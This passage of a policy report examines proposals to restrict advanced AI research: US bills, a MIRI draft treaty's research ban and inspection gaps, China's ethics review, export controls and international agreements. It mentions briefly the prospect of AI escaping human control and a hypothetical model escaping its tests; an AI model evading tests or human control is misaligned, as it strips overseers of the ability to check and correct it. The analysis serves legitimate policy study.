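The case for singling out this kind of research is that it could make every other danger arrive sooner. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These systems would then help build better successors, and years of progress might take months or less. Cotra calculated that, on a simple extrapolation from METR's findings, superintelligence would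 arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded.

The AI Security Institute is more cautious and says there are reasons progress could slow as well as speed up. But it warns that rapid automation could outpace people's ability to measure what new systems can do and to test their safeguards. This would be a problem even if AI never became superintelligent.

A narrow bill would let companies keep selling their existing products and would not require Congress to create a department first. But it would not stop a company from reaching superintelligence mainly by using more chips.

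A ban would also need a much better definition than the one in S. 5493, which Casar pointed to when the interviewer asked how a ban would work. If Congress banned only fully automated research, a company could comply by having one employee click "approve" before each experiment. If Congress banned any automation, it would outlaw how every leading AI company now works.

Regulating how companies use AI in research would avoid some of this, because it wouldn't require anyone to measure what a system could do in theory. For example, a law could require a named person to approve each large training run and to record which decisions people made and which they left to AI. It could also require a waiting period before a company used a new model for research, as Anthropic has tried voluntarily. An inspector with access to a company's records could check most of this. But the named person might approve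 work they no longer understood, and the inspector might not understand it either.

### Other ways to restrict advanced AI

Most federal AI bills have little to do with dangerous research. The law firm Steptoe's list of pending bills (2026) includes one to help copyright owners find out whether a company has trained a model on their work and another on fraudulent online advertising. The proposals below would affect the development of advanced AI more directly.

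| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Does training need permission? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; other advanced AI during the pause | Congress sets the bans; a new department approves releases | Banned for some systems; others need a plan filed first | Introduced |
| Narrower ban suggested by Casar | Recursive self-improvement | Not settled | Depends on the definition | Idea for the next Congress |
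| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Energy Department runs the tests; Congress considers further rules | No | Introduced |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | An imminent catastrophic risk from a model | A court, at the government's request | No | Not introduced; under revision |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | Congress, by passing an AI safety law | No, but new computing capacity stops | Introduced |

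Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require developers of large models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing the models. The text on Congress.wiki provides for classified tests by independent third parties. Each developer would get a report on the risks, and the programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control.

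The programme would therefore produce information rather than issue licences. A developer could train any model it liked, but CongressDocket reports a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules, or at least $365 million over a year. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

The bill's computing threshold is much easier to apply than a list of traits, because a company can count calculations and knows roughly how many it will need before training begins. As with any fixed cap on computing, however, a dangerous model may eventually be trained with less than the threshold. The bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it. A list of traits would cover an efficient but dangerous model, though a company might not discover the trait until the model already existed. A sensible law could use both, requiring tests for models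 above the computing threshold and basing any further steps on the results.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block models, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not, but would make that power hard to use. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the risk would only have had to be unreasonable. A judge might well accept that a model was dangerous to keep developing without believing that a catastrophe was imminent, and once one was imminent, a court order might come too late.

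Some senators have drafted a bill based on a duty of care. Such a duty generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court or regulator judges whether it did. The duty can adapt to new dangers without a list of traits. But companies don't need permission to begin, and they usually learn which precautions were reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

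Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed the data-centre moratorium, which would halt construction until Congress passed a law to keep AI companies from releasing harmful products. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the pause would give Congress time to write strong rules, and that Sanders feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes under way.

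Inspectors could easily enforce the moratorium because a large building site is hard to hide. It would also be national, so a developer could not avoid it by staying outside the city limits, as the Tucson developer did. But companies could keep using the chips they already have, including for the research that worries people most. The moratorium would restrict growth in every use of AI without stopping any particular experiment.

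Representative Ro Khanna of California, whose own bill is the Human Control Over AI Act, has also called for inspections and safety standards agreed with China.

### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would combine national rules for advanced AI with a three-year pre-emption of state rules. Jay Obernolte is a Republican from California and Lori Trahan is a Democrat from Massachusetts. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company said after the leak that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

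Supporters of pre-emption argue that an AI model is the same product in every state, and that complying with fifty sets of rules would waste effort that companies could spend on safety. This argument has some merit, although California and New York have so far avoided most of the problem by copying each other's rules.

The main danger is that a federal law could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act before federal rules are ready to replace them. If federal officials needed two years to write those rules, companies would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal one replaced it.

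AI could also change a lot in three years, and states could not respond to new dangers during that period, even though the next stronger law is quite likely to come from a state. Pre-emption would be worth accepting in exchange for a federal power to stop dangerous research, which no state has managed to enact, but not for a national version of the disclosure rules that the two states already have. The dispute over pre-emption also helped to defeat the recombinant DNA bills of 1977.

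### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls have found broad support for restricting AI, though the result depends partly on the question. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked people whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. The question combined safety with data security, so someone who cared only about data security would probably have chosen the rules too.

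The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asked 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 how the development of superhuman AI should proceed. It found that 64% wanted developers either to wait until they could prove it safe and controllable or never to build it, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes people with quite different positions, since someone who chose the first option might support the pause in S. 5493 and oppose the permanent ban.

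When the Pew Research Center asked a more general question in 2024, 58% of adults said they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said they worried more that it would go too far.

None of these questions mentioned prison, competition with China or the use of AI in AI research. The polls also came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds. The polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety, but they don't show how many would support this bill.

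### The election and the president

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. Sanders wanted the subject raised in the autumn campaign, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In November the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and they will take control in January.

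Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election results therefore do not amount to a vote for a ban. Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, which may make politicians less afraid of the industry. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

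Any bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump's position has varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", opposed what he described as a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

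A permanent ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. A rule that companies must keep people in charge of AI research has a better chance, since he could call it a guardrail. Congress could also put a narrow rule in the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump did veto one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

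## AI research across borders

If Congress banned the most advanced AI, the ban would not bind companies in Beijing. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, have drafted an international treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The researchers admit that the political will does not exist yet, but their draft is the most detailed attempt to write an international ban on AI research in legal language.

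Much of the draft limits computing. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Smaller runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored building. The draft lets people keep using existing models.

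These limits, like any fixed cap on computing, would weaken as training methods improved. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the fastest rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take a sixtieth as many in a year, close to the level the treaty leaves unsupervised. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts the research itself.

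### What Article VIII would restrict

The article covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
- ways to spread training across many small sites, or otherwise get round the computing limits;
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

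Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

An international office called the Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify all restricted work as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments could not do prohibited research or allow it in their territory. They also could not help with it elsewhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools and chips. The rule covers this many kinds of help because a company in one country could hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

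Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto accidentally discovers a way to train a general chatbot with a tenth of the usual computing power. Canada would need an agency that explains the rules to researchers like her and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If the division classified her method as prohibited, she would have to stop working on it and could not publish it or teach it to other students.

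Her case is fairly clear, but many would not be. FlashAttention made a standard calculation faster without making any model more capable, and lawyers could argue at length over whether the saving was "dramatic". *Article VIII*, another version of the text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders, would settle the question by covering any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". It also covers every approach to AI other than machine learning. That wording is easier to apply, but it would ban a great deal of harmless engineering.

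The division could redraw the boundary as AI changed. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move it immediately for up to 30 days. Some flexibility makes sense because a fixed definition would quickly go out of date, but researchers could never be sure that a legal project would still be legal a month later.

### How inspectors would check

Each country's agency would have to impose penalties severe enough to deter people. Internationally, officials could interview researchers, track where people who once did restricted work are now employed, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum.

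Few people do the work, which makes this more plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking compliance. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects. For known companies, Scher favours software that reads their code and calls in a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative, but a large drop is likely because no company could openly raise billions of dollars or hire hundreds of engineers to do illegal research.

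A government that cheats is much harder to catch. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and the draft treaty's inspection rules leave a serious gap. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, although no government has ever requested one.

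A refusal would at least give the other side some information, and both countries would keep spying on each other. As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear power carrying it out against the other based on an intelligence report.

Checking also gets harder as AI takes over more of the research. Inspectors can interview a scientist or notice that she has changed jobs, but an AI system that does the same work is a file somebody can copy. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips in a single cluster can run it afterwards. Once such a model existed, a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The draft proposed stopping before AI could automate AI research, and companies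 have since moved a good deal closer to that.

### Research that needs only eight chips

A small team could do a surprising amount of AI research without a secret data centre. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much computing power it took to develop each one. By those estimates, half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips.

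The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A team could therefore legally own twice the hardware needed for that half of the list, and only the research ban would prohibit the work. Scher calls clusters of 8 H100s "effectively undetectable".

The treaty would address this by having inspectors at big clusters read the training code and allow only techniques on an approved list. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody eventually has to test them on a big cluster. A team breaking the treaty might have many promising methods but no way to find out which ones work at scale. Barnett's list also includes only ideas that succeeded, so it leaves out the computing that other people used on ideas that failed.

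The treaty's computing limits would work well against methods that need large-scale testing, but would do little against a method that can be shown to work on a few chips or an entirely new approach to AI that doesn't need many chips. The treaty would probably slow algorithmic progress a lot without stopping it, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection.

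Governments have almost no experience monitoring algorithmic research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that such monitoring is not widespread, partly because officials worry about harming innovation and doubt they have the capacity to do it.

### A ban on teaching and publishing

Article VIII would interfere with scientific freedom more than anything governments tried in cryptography, where authors could usually still print their papers. In the United States, a treaty cannot override the Constitution, so a ban on publishing a training method would face the same objections as the encryption rules in Bernstein's case. The draft lets researchers ask the division where the boundary lies. Like the encryption rules, however, it sets no firm deadline for a decision and provides no appeal to a court, though national laws could add both.

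Scher and colleagues rely partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of this rule is unsettled because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

In Germany, the need to protect human life could justify a restriction, but a court would also ask whether the restriction was proportionate. Article VIII covers both methods that bring superintelligence much closer and chips that use less electricity, but a government could defend a ban on such a method more easily than a ban on the chips.

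Checking compliance could involve keeping a register of AI researchers and monitoring their jobs and work computers, and a government could easily use these tools against dissidents. Scher warns about political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That risk is a reason to restrict AI companies, but judges and legislators would still need to supervise whoever enforces the restrictions.

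### Who would answer to voters?

Under the draft, the Executive Council can amend the treaty whenever its members agree. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote, and the draft does not require any parliament to approve changes. American voters could at least replace the president who instructs their representative. Chinese citizens have no such choice, and Indian or French voters would live with decisions their own governments could not block.

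A newly elected government could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Voters would also find it hard to judge how well the system was working, because the results of official model tests are secret by default, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

In Cambridge, residents could read the ordinance and vote out the councillors who had passed it. No international agreement could give the public that much control, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, yet it has 191 members. But the drafters could have made the agreement more accountable to the public without weakening the ban. For example, they could have required national legislatures to approve amendments and made the Research Controls division publish its reasons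 wherever publication was safe.

### Ethics review in China

China already requires some AI researchers to get an ethics committee's approval before they start work. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, in force since December 2023, apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, whoever funds the research. An institution whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a committee of at least seven people, including outsiders and specialists in ethics and law.

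Some projects then need a second review by a panel of at least five experts that a government authority organises. Three of the seven categories concern AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

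The industry ministry published a draft of AI-specific measures for comment in August 2025, and it kept the same three categories.

On paper, this is stronger than anything in American law, because officials can review a private company's project in advance. The second category could cover almost any popular chatbot, but it reflects the government's concern with controlling opinion. A model that only designs better models might not fall into any of the three. Projects can also skip the expert panel if another official approval already includes ethical requirements. The measures don't require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the system has ever stopped a dangerous experiment.

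### Export rules in Beijing and Washington

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the prohibited list includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or essential government work. Other technologies would need a licence.

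Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The timing makes that a little hard to believe, but China does update this list from time to time.

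A month later the United States closed a gap in its controls. American rules had long restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, so Chinese companies rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Since 19 November, the operator of a data centre with advanced American chips has needed a licence to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

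The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements", and did not mention accidents or loss of control (BIS 2026).

Neither American nor Chinese export rules make any experiment illegal at home, so a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing may train any model its chips can handle. The American rule can still slow dangerous research in China by making computing power scarce there, but it slows harmless research just as much.

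### Would the research just move abroad?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that restricting research in one country only sends it elsewhere. This argument conflates two possibilities, that American companies would move abroad and that Chinese companies would overtake them without moving.

Leaving would be difficult because a company that left California would need new data centres on a similar scale and American chips to fill them. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power they could identify and China had 15%, though their data covered only 10–20% of the world total. The US government can set conditions on biology research abroad only where it funds the work, but its chip rules apply even to people who have never taken American money. Individual researchers could move more easily, and Barnett worries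 that some would go to countries that refuse inspections, though they would still have to find enough chips there.

The more serious possibility is that other countries would overtake one that paused. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One of Reuters' sources on the cryptography findings put the gap at 90 days. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models.

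China has far less computing power, however. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

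That forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which is unlikely. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Chinese chips are also improving. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Answering users' questions is easier than training a leading model, but using Huawei chips for it frees other chips for training.

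A supporter of restraint can accept all this and still reply that the leader can use a lead of three to six months to work on safety without falling behind. Chip controls can lengthen that lead. The follower also learns from the leader by reading its research and training on its models' answers, so a pause in American releases would probably slow Chinese progress too.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, develops a plan along these lines. It suggests setting thresholds in advance for the riskiest automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or useful products. IFP also suggests strengthening chip controls, building a data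 centre whose activities other countries could verify, and using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare joint guidelines.

This is a good case for a short pause, or for rules that delay a company by a few weeks, but not for a permanent ban in one country. American stem-cell research recovered within a few years of Bush's restrictions, partly through work with foreign partners, and AI companies would have far more money at stake. Chip controls may also make China less willing to negotiate limits on its research with a government that is trying to hold that research back.

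In the long term, states therefore have to reach an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, but that arms control shows even rivals can cooperate against an extreme shared danger. MIRI suggests that the United States and China start with much smaller steps than its proposed treaty, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and later notify each other of major training runs.

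### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits how AI is used, but governments have been much more reluctant to limit research. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use.

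The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

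The shared warnings could help a company that learned how a rival's model had escaped its tests to check its own systems for the same weakness. But each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The call also does nothing about the fear that makes both leading countries reluctant to slow down, because neither is taking part.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Secretary-General cannot make governments negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade them. If governments met the deadline, the framework would be ready in November 2027. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated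 that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If that happened, inspectors could no longer rely on interviewing the researchers.
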